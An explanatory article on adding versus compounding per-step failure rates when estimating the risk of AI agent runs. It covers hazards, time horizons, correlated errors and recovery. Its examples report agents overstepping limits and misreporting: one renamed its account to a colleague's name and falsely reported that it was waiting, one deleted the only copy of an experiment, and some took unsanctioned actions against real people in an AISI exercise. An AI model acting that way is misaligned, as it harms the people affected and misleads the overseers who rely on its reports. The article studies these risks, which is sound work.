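# Adding or compounding per-step failure rates in AI safety risk reports

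## What is a per-step failure rate, and how is a total calculated from it?

A per-step failure rate is the probability that an AI system does something wrong in a single action. AI developers and outside testers publish many such figures in safety reports, along with rates per attack attempt, per completed task and per model version. Someone deciding whether to use the system usually wants to know the total risk over all those actions, attempts, tasks or versions. The two common ways to calculate it are adding and compounding. Adding means summing the separate probabilities of failure. Compounding means multiplying the probabilities that nothing goes wrong and subtracting the product from one. The results nearly agree when the total is small but differ widely when it is large, because adding gives the expected number of failures and compounding gives the probability of at least one.

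Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) to answer customer email. A step is one action or one call to the model, such as opening a message, looking up an order or sending a reply. A run, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete attempt at a task, such as clearing the morning's inbox, and may take a hundred steps. A release is one version of the model that the developer puts into use, internally or externally. Exposure is the number of steps, runs, attempts or releases in which a failure could occur. If the failure is sending a reply to the wrong customer, the cumulative risk over a stated exposure is the probability that this happens at least once, and the expected count is the average number of times it happens. The expected count can be greater than one, but the cumulative risk can't because it is a probability.

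The unit of exposure is partly a matter of choice, and it can change the failure rate enormously. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague for the location of a code repository. It changed the name on its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Of the 98 actions in the run, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and both were wrong. Dividing these two mistakes by all actions gives a failure rate of about 2%, while dividing them by the number of outside changes gives 100%. Either rate gives the right total as long as the exposure is counted in the same unit.

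### The two formulas

Take n steps, each with failure probability p, and give every step a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average score of one step is p. The number of failures in the run is the sum of the scores, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

expected count = n × p.

For cumulative risk it is easier to start from the runs in which nothing goes wrong. One step goes right with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the probabilities at the others, all n go right with probability (1 − p)^n. Every other run contains at least one failure, so

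cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a failure rate of 0.1% per step, the two formulas give these values:

| Steps (n) | Adding: n × p | Compounding: 1 − (1 − p)^n | Gap, in percentage points | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | expected count of 1 | 63% | 37 | 50 |

The last column, n(n − 1)p²/2, is an upper bound on how much the added total exceeds the compounded one. Adding counts a run with k ≥ 1 failures k times, while compounding counts it once, so the excess is k − 1. Such a run contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs of failing steps, which is never less than k − 1. The average excess is therefore no larger than the average number of failing pairs. That average is n(n − 1)p²/2, because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps and, under independence, both steps in a pair fail with probability p².

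The choice between adding and compounding hardly matters when the expected count, n × p, is small. As a fraction of the sum, the gap between the two results is at most (n − 1)p/2, or roughly half the expected count. When the expected count is 0.1, adding gives a cumulative risk of 10% instead of 9.5%, an overstatement of about 5% of its value. The uncertainty in most measured rates is much larger. For example, an estimate based on five observed failures has a standard error of nearly half its value.

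At 1,000 steps, the choice between adding and compounding matters a good deal. Adding gives an expected count of 1 failure, but about 37% of runs of that length contain none. Wang and colleagues give a similar example with a higher failure rate. If each step is correct 99% of the time, the chance of an entirely correct run falls below one half at 69 steps. Adding the failure rates over those 69 steps gives 0.69, while compounding them gives a 0.50 chance of at least one failure.

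### Compounding gives the smaller figure

Compounding a per-step failure rate gives a lower total than adding it for any run longer than one step. Writers on agent reliability sometimes conclude the opposite because success probabilities multiply. LayerLens' *The Compounding Math Engineers Miss When They Dismiss Agent Failures*, a blog post by a company that sells evaluation software for agents, makes a typical version of this claim. It says that a 5% failure rate per step becomes 40% over a ten-step run because "The math is multiplicative, not additive." The 40% is correct for independent steps, since 1 − 0.95^10 is 0.401, but adding would give 50%. For the post's other two run lengths, five and twenty steps, compounding gives 23% and 64%, while adding gives 25% and 100%.

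The confusion may come from compound interest, where (1 + r)^n exceeds 1 + n × r because each year's interest also earns interest. The failure formula subtracts the rate instead of adding it. Each further step adds a little less to the total than the one before, because only runs with no earlier failure can add to the total, and fewer of those remain after each step.

LayerLens is still right that a respectable per-step score can go with a poor result for whole runs. Either method supports that warning, and in one place the post understates it: it gives 65% full-run success for 90% accuracy over 15 steps, where 0.9^15 is about 21%. (The 65% would be about right for four steps.)

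In 1,000 independent ten-step runs with a 5% failure rate at each step, where each run continues after a failure, an average of 599 runs have no failures, 315 have one and 86 have two or more. That makes 500 failures in all, spread over 401 runs. Both methods are correct, but adding gives the number of failures, while compounding gives the number of runs with at least one failure.

### What remains true without independence

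Independence is a strong assumption for an agent because each step starts from the state the earlier steps left. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, report that errors on real agent runs are coupled. The derivation of the expected count above does not assume independence, so the sum of the per-step rates is the correct average number of failures however the steps are connected.

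Cumulative risk does depend on how failures at different steps are connected. If each of n steps fails at rate p, cumulative risk can be as low as p, when a shared cause makes the steps fail all together or not at all. It cannot be lower, because every run whose first step fails contains a failure. It can be as high as n × p, capped at 1, when failures overlap as little as possible. This upper limit comes from the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, builds on this bound for chains of security decisions, where a first stage classifies network traffic and a second identifies the attack. The bound holds there regardless of how each stage was designed or tested.

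These limits can be far apart. For 1,000 steps with a 0.1% failure rate each, they are 0.1% and 100%, and the total is 63% if the steps are independent. For ten steps at the same rate, the limits are 0.1% and 1%. Adding and compounding then give totals within 0.005 percentage points of each other, but both are about ten times too high if a single shared problem causes every failure. So when totals are small, the dependence between steps deserves far more attention than the choice of formula.

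Multiplication can also err in the dangerous direction. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying predicts that a quarter of runs succeed, but none do if the second step succeeds only when the first has failed. If both steps always succeed or fail together, half the runs succeed.

Li proves that a shared cause of failure lowers cumulative risk when any single failure does the harm, but raises it in backup systems, where engineers learn to fear shared causes. Suppose two components each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, at least one fails in 19% of cases and both fail in 1%. If they always fail together, both figures are 10%. The shared cause therefore cuts the risk from 19% to 10% for a chain of two steps in which either failure does the harm, and raises it from 1% to 10% for two safeguards that must both fail before any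 harm is done.

Some data on joint failures can narrow the range. For two steps, the exact total is the sum of the two rates minus the probability that both fail. For more than two steps, Li shows that subtracting the overlap of every pair gives only a lower limit on the risk. For example, if three steps each fail 10% of the time, always together, the sum is 30% and the three overlaps are 10% each, so the result is zero, although the true risk is 10%. To get a valid upper limit, Li subtracts overlaps only along a tree, which is a set of pairs that links all the steps without closing a loop. A tree for three steps has two pairs, so the upper limit in this example is 30% − 20% = 10%, which equals the true risk.

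With three or more steps, knowing exactly how often each pair of steps fails together is not enough to determine the total risk, meaning the chance that at least one step fails. Suppose that each of three steps fails half the time and that any two of them are independent. The total risk is 87.5% if all three are independent together. It is 75% if the third step fails exactly when one but not both of the first two fail, and 100% if the third step fails exactly when the first two have the same outcome.

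The improvement over the plain sum (the union bound) can be small. On Li's two-stage intrusion-detection pipeline, a large joint audit of both stages gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound. A limit built from separate certificates for each stage, plus a bound on their overlap, was only 0.6% tighter on average. These results come from a single-author preprint, and having only two stages limits the possible gain, because the sum can exceed the true risk by at most a factor of two. The sum can overstate the risk by much more in a long run where failures have a strong shared cause.

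### Hazards, and how to compound correctly

Compounding is exact without independence if the right rate goes into it. The hazard at a step is the probability of failing there given that no failure has happened before. Write h₁ for the hazard at the first step, h₂ for the hazard at the second, and so on. The probability of getting through n steps without a failure, called survival, is then

survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ),

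and cumulative risk is one minus survival. This is just the chain rule for conditional probabilities, so the hazards may rise, fall or depend on earlier events. Wang and colleagues give it as the general form for a failure from which the run cannot return, and treat the constant-rate formula as a baseline only. Their hazard is an average over all the histories that reach a given step without failing; a particular run may face a higher or a lower one.

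In Lin and colleagues' two-step example, the second step's ordinary failure rate is one half, but its hazard is 1 because it always fails when the first step has succeeded. Survival is therefore 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is correct, whereas the ordinary rates gave a quarter. An analyst who measures failures over all steps, including those after a first failure, has not measured the hazard and may get a very inaccurate total by multiplying.

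Li proves that if the hazard never exceeds a, the cumulative risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − a)^n. In *TRACE*, a paper about attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show a matching lower bound. If the hazard is at least b at every turn, the chance of at least one unsafe turn in n turns is at least 1 − (1 − b)^n. Together, these results extend the formula to dependent steps, provided that the hazard stays within a known range.

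Three steps with hazards of 1%, 2% and 5% have a combined survival probability of 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9217, so the cumulative risk is 7.83%, slightly below the plain sum of 8%. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. Adding −ln(1 − h) for each hazard h gives 0.01005 + 0.02020 + 0.05129 ≈ 0.0815, and survival is e^(−0.0815) ≈ 0.9217. For a small hazard, −ln(1 − h) is barely larger than h, so plain addition works well at low rates, while the logarithmic version stays exact at high ones.

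The total can also be calculated exactly, without logarithms, by adding the unconditional probabilities that the *first* failure occurs at each step. Every run that fails has exactly one first failure, so the sum counts each failed run once and leaves out repeat failures, as compounding does. The probability for a given step is its hazard times the survival up to that point. In the three-step example this gives 1%, then 0.99 × 2% = 1.98%, then 0.99 × 0.98 × 5% = 4.85%, and the total is again 7.83%. For the ten independent steps at 5%, the first-failure probabilities shrink from 5% at the first step to 3.15% at the tenth and sum to 40%.

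The probability that the first failure occurs at a given step is never larger than the hazard at that step, so the sum of the hazards is an upper limit on cumulative risk. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this in a proof about a model that works through a problem one step at a time. The proof assumes a limit on the chance of a local mistake at each valid state the process reaches. The chance of overall failure is then at most the sum of those limits, even though the state, the available options and the local error rate may all depend on the earlier steps.

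### Choosing the total to fit the harm

Li and colleagues use separate symbols for the two totals, the expected number of unsafe turns in a conversation and the probability that at least one turn is unsafe. The probability is never larger than the expected number. They also warn that the average rate per turn, which is the expected number divided by the number of turns, differs from the share of conversations in which an attack succeeds. For example, ten-turn conversations could average one unsafe turn each because every conversation has exactly one, or because one conversation in ten is unsafe at every turn and the rest have no unsafe turns. The rate per turn is 10% in both cases, but the share of conversations with an unsafe turn is 100% in the first and 10% in the second.

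For recurring harms whose losses add up, the expected count is the natural total. If the email agent sometimes refunds the wrong amount, the company wants to know how many wrong refunds to expect in a month, which it can multiply by the average loss. It doesn't need to assume that the errors are independent. Cumulative risk would be nearly useless here because, over enough refunds, it approaches 100% for both good and bad agents.

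Cumulative risk is the right total for a harm that must not happen even once, such as an email that gives an outsider the customers' passwords. Later correct steps cannot undo the failure; as Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent". A second copy of the same email adds little to the damage, so a total that counts both copies overstates the danger. If only the expected count is available, it can serve as an upper bound on cumulative risk, but the bound is uninformative once the count reaches 1, since no probability can exceed 1.

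A shared cause of failure can change the chance of at least one failure without changing the expected number. Over 1,000 runs with a 0.1% failure rate per run, the expected number of failures is 1 whether or not the runs are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. If a single hidden fault makes all the runs fail or succeed together, there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 failures and otherwise there are none. The average cost of wrong refunds is the same in both cases, though in the second it would arrive all at once. The chance that the passwords ever get out is more than 600 times higher when the runs are independent.

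## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate per step?

Applying one failure rate to every step of a run assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has made no mistake so far is as likely to make its first at step 1,000 as at step 1. But in the data, agents' success on long tasks falls more slowly than a constant hazard implies, which suggests that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Experiments within single runs show that some models make more mistakes once they have made one. This is compatible with a declining hazard, because the hazard concerns only the first failure.

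### LeCun's argument

The constant-rate formula owes much of its fame in AI to Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, who used it to argue that language models are bound to fail at long answers. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew all possible answers as a tree of token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the smaller tree, and no later token can bring it back, then

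P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

for an answer of n tokens. With e = 0.1%, an answer of 5,000 tokens is correct only 0.7% of the time. LeCun's slide concludes: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

Critics have mostly accepted the algebra and disputed the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) questions whether errors in trained models are independent and impossible to recover from, especially when a separate verifier guides the model. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth.

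The formula requires that the hazard e, the probability of an error at a token given no earlier errors, stays constant and that an answer never recovers from an error. Under these conditions, compounding is exact even if the tokens are not fully independent.

Even where both conditions hold, the practical conclusion depends on the size of e. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

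n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

For a 50% chance of success, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate tenfold and lengthens the feasible task from 69 steps to 693. A gain that looks trivial on a short test can therefore matter a great deal on a long one. In one of their tests, GPT-5 looked up and added 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate per step were constant, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

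### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to data from METR, a research organisation that tests how long the tasks AI agents can complete are. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. An agent's 50% horizon, written T50, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task.

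The formula follows in three lines. Cut a task of t minutes into many short intervals of length d, and let the chance of failing in each be c × d. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − c × d)^(t/d), which approaches e^(−ct) as the intervals shrink (here e is the usual constant, 2.718…). Success is one half when t = T50, so c = ln 2 / T50, and therefore

success = 2^(−t/T50).

T50 is thus a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

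Solving for t gives the longest task that an agent completes with probability p, which is T50 × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32 × T50, the 90% horizon is 0.15 × T50, and the 99% horizon is T50/69. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes.

Ord's evidence for a constant hazard was suggestive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard would then imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. He also drew a constant-hazard curve through the success rates of six agents and found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He did no formal statistical comparison, and he presented the constant hazard as a baseline against which to look for departures.

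Ord noticed one departure from a constant hazard rate, in the human results. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would give about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as 6%, which is correct for 6-hour tasks.)

Ord's rate is also per minute of human work, and a rate that is constant per minute need not be constant per agent step. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. If both kinds of task had the same hazard per minute, the hazard per tool call would be about three times as high for the document tasks.

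### Hazards that fall as a task goes on

Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which lets the hazard change with time. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), where t is the elapsed task time and k is the shape parameter. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as with a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, it drops by 24% each time t doubles.

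Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and for humans. The estimates for leading models clustered between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human estimate was about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but k did not correlate with model size. Hamilton cautions that the fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data, particularly for older models that failed almost every task.

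The human value of k fits the departure from a constant failure rate that Ord noticed. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the curve predicts a 22% success rate at 12 hours. This checks the curve's fit but is not independent evidence, since both figures come from the same METR data.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models.

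METR itself uses a logistic curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The 80% horizon is then T50 × (1/4)^(1/β). In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original task suite is such that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. That corresponds to β = 0.87 and an 80% horizon of 0.20 × T50. Whenever β is 1 or less, the logistic curve also has a hazard that falls throughout the task. Hamilton and METR therefore disagree about the exact shape of the decline, while both curves depart from a constant hazard in the same direction.

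The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 20 hours | Success at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3 h 13 min | 8.7 min | 25% | 0.1% |
| Logistic, β = 0.87 | 2 h 1 min | 3 min | 35% | 12% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 s | 35% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (the human value) | 28 min | 0.4 s | 41% | 20% |

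If the hazard falls over the course of a task, an analyst who knows only the 50% horizon (T50) and assumes a constant hazard will underestimate the success rate on tasks longer than T50 and overestimate it on shorter ones. The overestimate matters more for anyone who needs high reliability.

We can't tell from the existing data how large that mistake is. Of the models that Hamilton compared, the Weibull curve fitted seven better and the logistic curve fitted seven better. The two curves are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success but differ widely outside that range. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic's, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's suite has about 230.

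### Testing the constant rate on a newer model

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring model in March 2026. A constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, but the 80% horizon on METR's fitted curve is about 70 minutes. This gap is larger than the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some of that gap comes from the fitting method. METR reads both horizons off one curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. As an experiment, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes.

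Errors in the estimated task lengths distort the curve in the same direction. METR made a rough correction for these errors using several curves, both on all its tasks and on the private ones alone. The corrected 80% horizons are 17% to 23% as long as their 50% horizons. A constant hazard would make this ratio 32%, and the uncorrected estimate puts it at 10%. METR warns against relying on the corrected numbers, but they suggest that the departure from a constant hazard is real and that the raw figures exaggerate it.

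The estimates for single models are noisier still. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a human-like k, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, but he was puzzled to find that the fitted value was similar to those of other agents. A possible explanation is that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise. In METR's tests on held-out tasks, a logistic curve with one common slope for all models predicted results better than curves with a separate slope for each.

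### When in a run do agents go wrong?

METR's data record only whether each attempt passed or failed, not when it went wrong, so an agent that fails a four-hour task may have gone wrong in the first minute or the last. Hamilton inferred a falling hazard by comparing success on short tasks with success on long ones. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the hazard were constant within each task.

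Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and located the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. If the hazard were constant along a run, the median would be that early only if about 98% of runs failed. The result therefore fits a hazard that is highest near the start, but it is weak evidence because a language model did the annotation and because agents often continue for many extra steps after going wrong, which makes the fault look early as a share of the run.

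### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on how mistakes affect later steps. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan, so any mistake was an error in execution. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

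Per-turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include false totals at a chosen rate, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. Length had little effect on models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but they still did worse after errors. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before they answer, did equally well at turn 100 whether the history was right or wrong.

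The size of the effect in ordinary agent work is less certain. The same researchers judged that 20% of the annotated failures they reviewed from the agent benchmark GAIA, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld resembled this pattern. They concede that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

A mistake can make later mistakes more likely, but this does not make flawless runs rarer than the constant-rate formula predicts, because the effect begins only after a run has stopped being flawless. The hazard at turn 100 is the error rate after 99 correct turns, so only the effect of length can raise it. Multiplying together each turn's accuracy across all runs, including those with earlier mistakes, would therefore underestimate the share of flawless runs. The effect of earlier mistakes does increase the expected number of errors, which matters for tasks that can tolerate a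 few.

### Does correlation push success below the formula?

Khanal and colleagues argue that AI agents do not fail at a constant rate per step. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and found that average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 51% on tasks that take 30 to 120 minutes. They argue that this decline is faster than a constant failure rate allows, and they attribute this to positive correlation between errors, meaning that an agent that has made one error is more likely to make another. In an appendix, they derive an upper limit on the chance of a run without errors, and this limit falls as the correlation grows.

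That limit is wrong. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, both succeed in 90% of runs, but the appendix's formula gives a maximum of 75%. The derivation correctly shows that correlation increases the variance of the number of failures. But when the average number is fixed, a larger variance usually means that the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with none.

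The same holds for longer runs in which one error makes another more likely. Suppose an agent errs at 5% of steps on average, and an error has a 50% chance of leading to another at the next step. To keep the average at 5%, the chance of an error after a correct step must be 2.6%. A run of 20 steps is then flawless 57% of the time, compared with 36% if the errors were independent. Exceptions are possible with three or more steps, but confusion that persists, as Khanal and colleagues describe it, raises the chance of a flawless run at a given average error rate.

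Khanal and colleagues' measurements do not show that models generally do worse than predicted either. They predict success on long tasks by raising a model's success rate on short tasks to the fourth power, and they cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22% against a prediction of 33%. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral Small 3.2, for instance, scored 63% against a prediction of 30%, although some of the other margins are within the statistical error. But on medium tasks, for which they square the short-task rate, six of the ten did worse than predicted.

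The result depends heavily on the choice of exponent. An exponent of four is reasonable if length is measured in tool calls, since the paper's example of a short software task takes 4 to 6 calls and its example of a long one takes 15 to 25. But Ord measures length in human working time, and by that measure every long task is at least six times as long as every short one. With an exponent of six, all ten models beat the prediction.

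Where success falls faster than the formula predicts, the likelier explanations are that the failure rate per step rises even during flawless runs, or that longer tasks contain harder steps. The paper has evidence for harder steps. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Since the first subtask comes before most of the run has happened, a simpler reading is that long tasks have harder or longer openings, though Khanal and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of correlated errors. The decline also varies with the kind of work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

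The test software may also have made the hazard rise, because it cut off any run that exceeded 120,000 input tokens. Long tasks are more likely than short ones to reach that limit, and the resulting failures reflect the token budget as much as the agent.

### Recovery

LeCun's second assumption, that a mistake is final, can matter more than whether the rate is constant. A model with three states shows how much. A run is clean while it contains no uncorrected mistake, contaminated while it contains a mistake the agent could still fix, and failed once it is beyond repair. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run fails with probability b, returns to clean with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated.

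Let q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. These values are illustrative, not measured. If a run starts clean, the shares after 100 steps are as follows.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Contaminations that eventually end in failure | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 77% |

The middle column is b/(b + r), the chance that failure comes before recovery. With r = 0.25 it is 0.05/0.30, or one in six. Contamination strikes about 3% of steps, so a run fails at roughly 0.5% of steps instead of 3%. (The exact long-run hazard is 0.46%, because about 9% of surviving runs are contaminated at any moment and cannot become contaminated again until they recover.)

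With e = 0.03, LeCun's formula gives 0.97^100, or about 5%. This is the correct share of runs with no mistakes in every row of the table, because recovery does not prevent the first mistake. But for r = 0.25, the share of runs that have not failed is thirteen times the formula's result. The error rate per step is the same in every row, so readers of an evaluation that reports only that rate cannot tell an agent that fails 89% of long runs from one that fails 36%.

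In this model, the hazard of final failure starts at zero, because contamination has to come first, and then rises to a steady level. Recovery lowers that level but does not make the hazard keep falling. To explain the pattern in METR's data, the model would also need differences between tasks, or agents that become more reliable as they work.

There is little direct evidence on how often agents recover. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the mistake appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty state. These figures show how recovery fails, but they cannot be used to estimate r because the study excludes every run in which the agent corrected itself and succeeded. Sinha and colleagues' results do not provide a value for r either,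 because their thinking models added the next number correctly despite earlier errors but did not go back to correct the total.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking themselves without outside information. It also lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. If recovery requires outside information, r depends on the task and its surroundings as much as on the model. A coding agent can run a test suite, find its mistake and try again. But r is zero for an irreversible failure, such as sending a password to a stranger, even if the agent notices the error.

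## Can a failure rate per action describe the safety of a whole run?

A failure rate per action gives the expected number of safety violations in a run, but not the chance that the run contains at least one, because the rate can be the same whether violations are concentrated in a few runs or spread over many. The rate can also miss harm entirely, because a series of actions may do damage even if each is acceptable on its own.

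### Why a safety violation differs from a task error

Agents can often correct their task errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs. Software-engineering agents that made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, largely because failing tests exposed the problem.

Completing a task does not undo an earlier safety violation, such as a leaked password. Rahman and colleagues also audited their runs for safety and found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Some of these actions occurred in runs that counted as solved on the benchmark. In one such run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

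Researchers who study violations build this permanence into their definitions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as unsafe from its first forbidden action onwards, even if someone later repairs the damage. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats a violation as an absorbing state, which a run can enter but never leave. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a set of agent runs for testing safety auditors, leaves out ordinary bugs and keeps only failures with irreversible or high-stakes consequences. Its example is an agent that reschedules a meeting and sends private notes to the wrong contact.

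Testers can estimate the cumulative risk of such harms from the share of runs with at least one violation.

### The same rate with different shares of unsafe runs

Suppose a tester watches 100 runs of 200 actions each and counts 20 violations in the 20,000 actions, a rate of 0.1% per action. Compounding this rate over 200 actions gives 1 − 0.999^200, or an estimate that 18% of runs are unsafe. The true share is 20% if every violation happened in a different run, but 2% if ten happened in one run and ten in another.

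The missing number is the average count of violations in the runs that have any. Call it m. The total number of violations equals the number of unsafe runs times m, so dividing by the number of runs and rearranging gives

share of unsafe runs = n × p / m,

where n is the number of actions per run and p is the rate per action. In the example, n × p is 0.2, and m is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Independent violations would give an m of about 1.1. The formula holds however the violations depend on one another, but nobody can work out m from p.

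Bunching of violations in a few runs also weakens the evidence for the measured rate. Two runs with ten violations each are closer to two observations than to twenty. If the tester had missed one of those runs, the measured rate per action would have been half as high.

Task errors, at least, cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The figures for computer use were 5.3% and 58.1%. If only the previous step affected the next, the software agents would make errors on about 4.8% of steps. A run of 28 steps, the average length in that part of the study, would then have a 58% chance of containing an error, compared with 75% if errors occurred independently at that same rate.

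Errors causing other errors may explain only part of that pattern. A hard task can produce errors throughout a run, so when hard and easy tasks are pooled, wrong steps tend to follow wrong steps even if one doesn't cause the next. Both explanations make m larger. But these figures are for task errors, so they don't establish that safety violations cluster to the same degree. The 65 unsafe actions affected at most 2.6% of the 2,518 runs, and possibly far fewer.

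### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise in its *Incident Report*. Agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

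Therefore, 8.2% of runs contained at least one unsanctioned action. If the 19 actions had occurred independently across the runs, about 14% of runs, or 17 to 18 of them, would have contained at least one.

These totals combine seven models with very different records. AISI reports that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Share expected if actions were independent |
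|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) | 6% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 19 | 10 (8.2%) | 14% |

The pooled 8.2% is not a good estimate for any of the models. Most of the actions came from one model, so pooling could make them look bunched within runs, but this explains little of the gap between 14% and 8.2%. If each model's actions were spread independently over its own runs, about 13% of the 122 runs would still contain at least one. Most of the gap therefore comes from bunching within runs.

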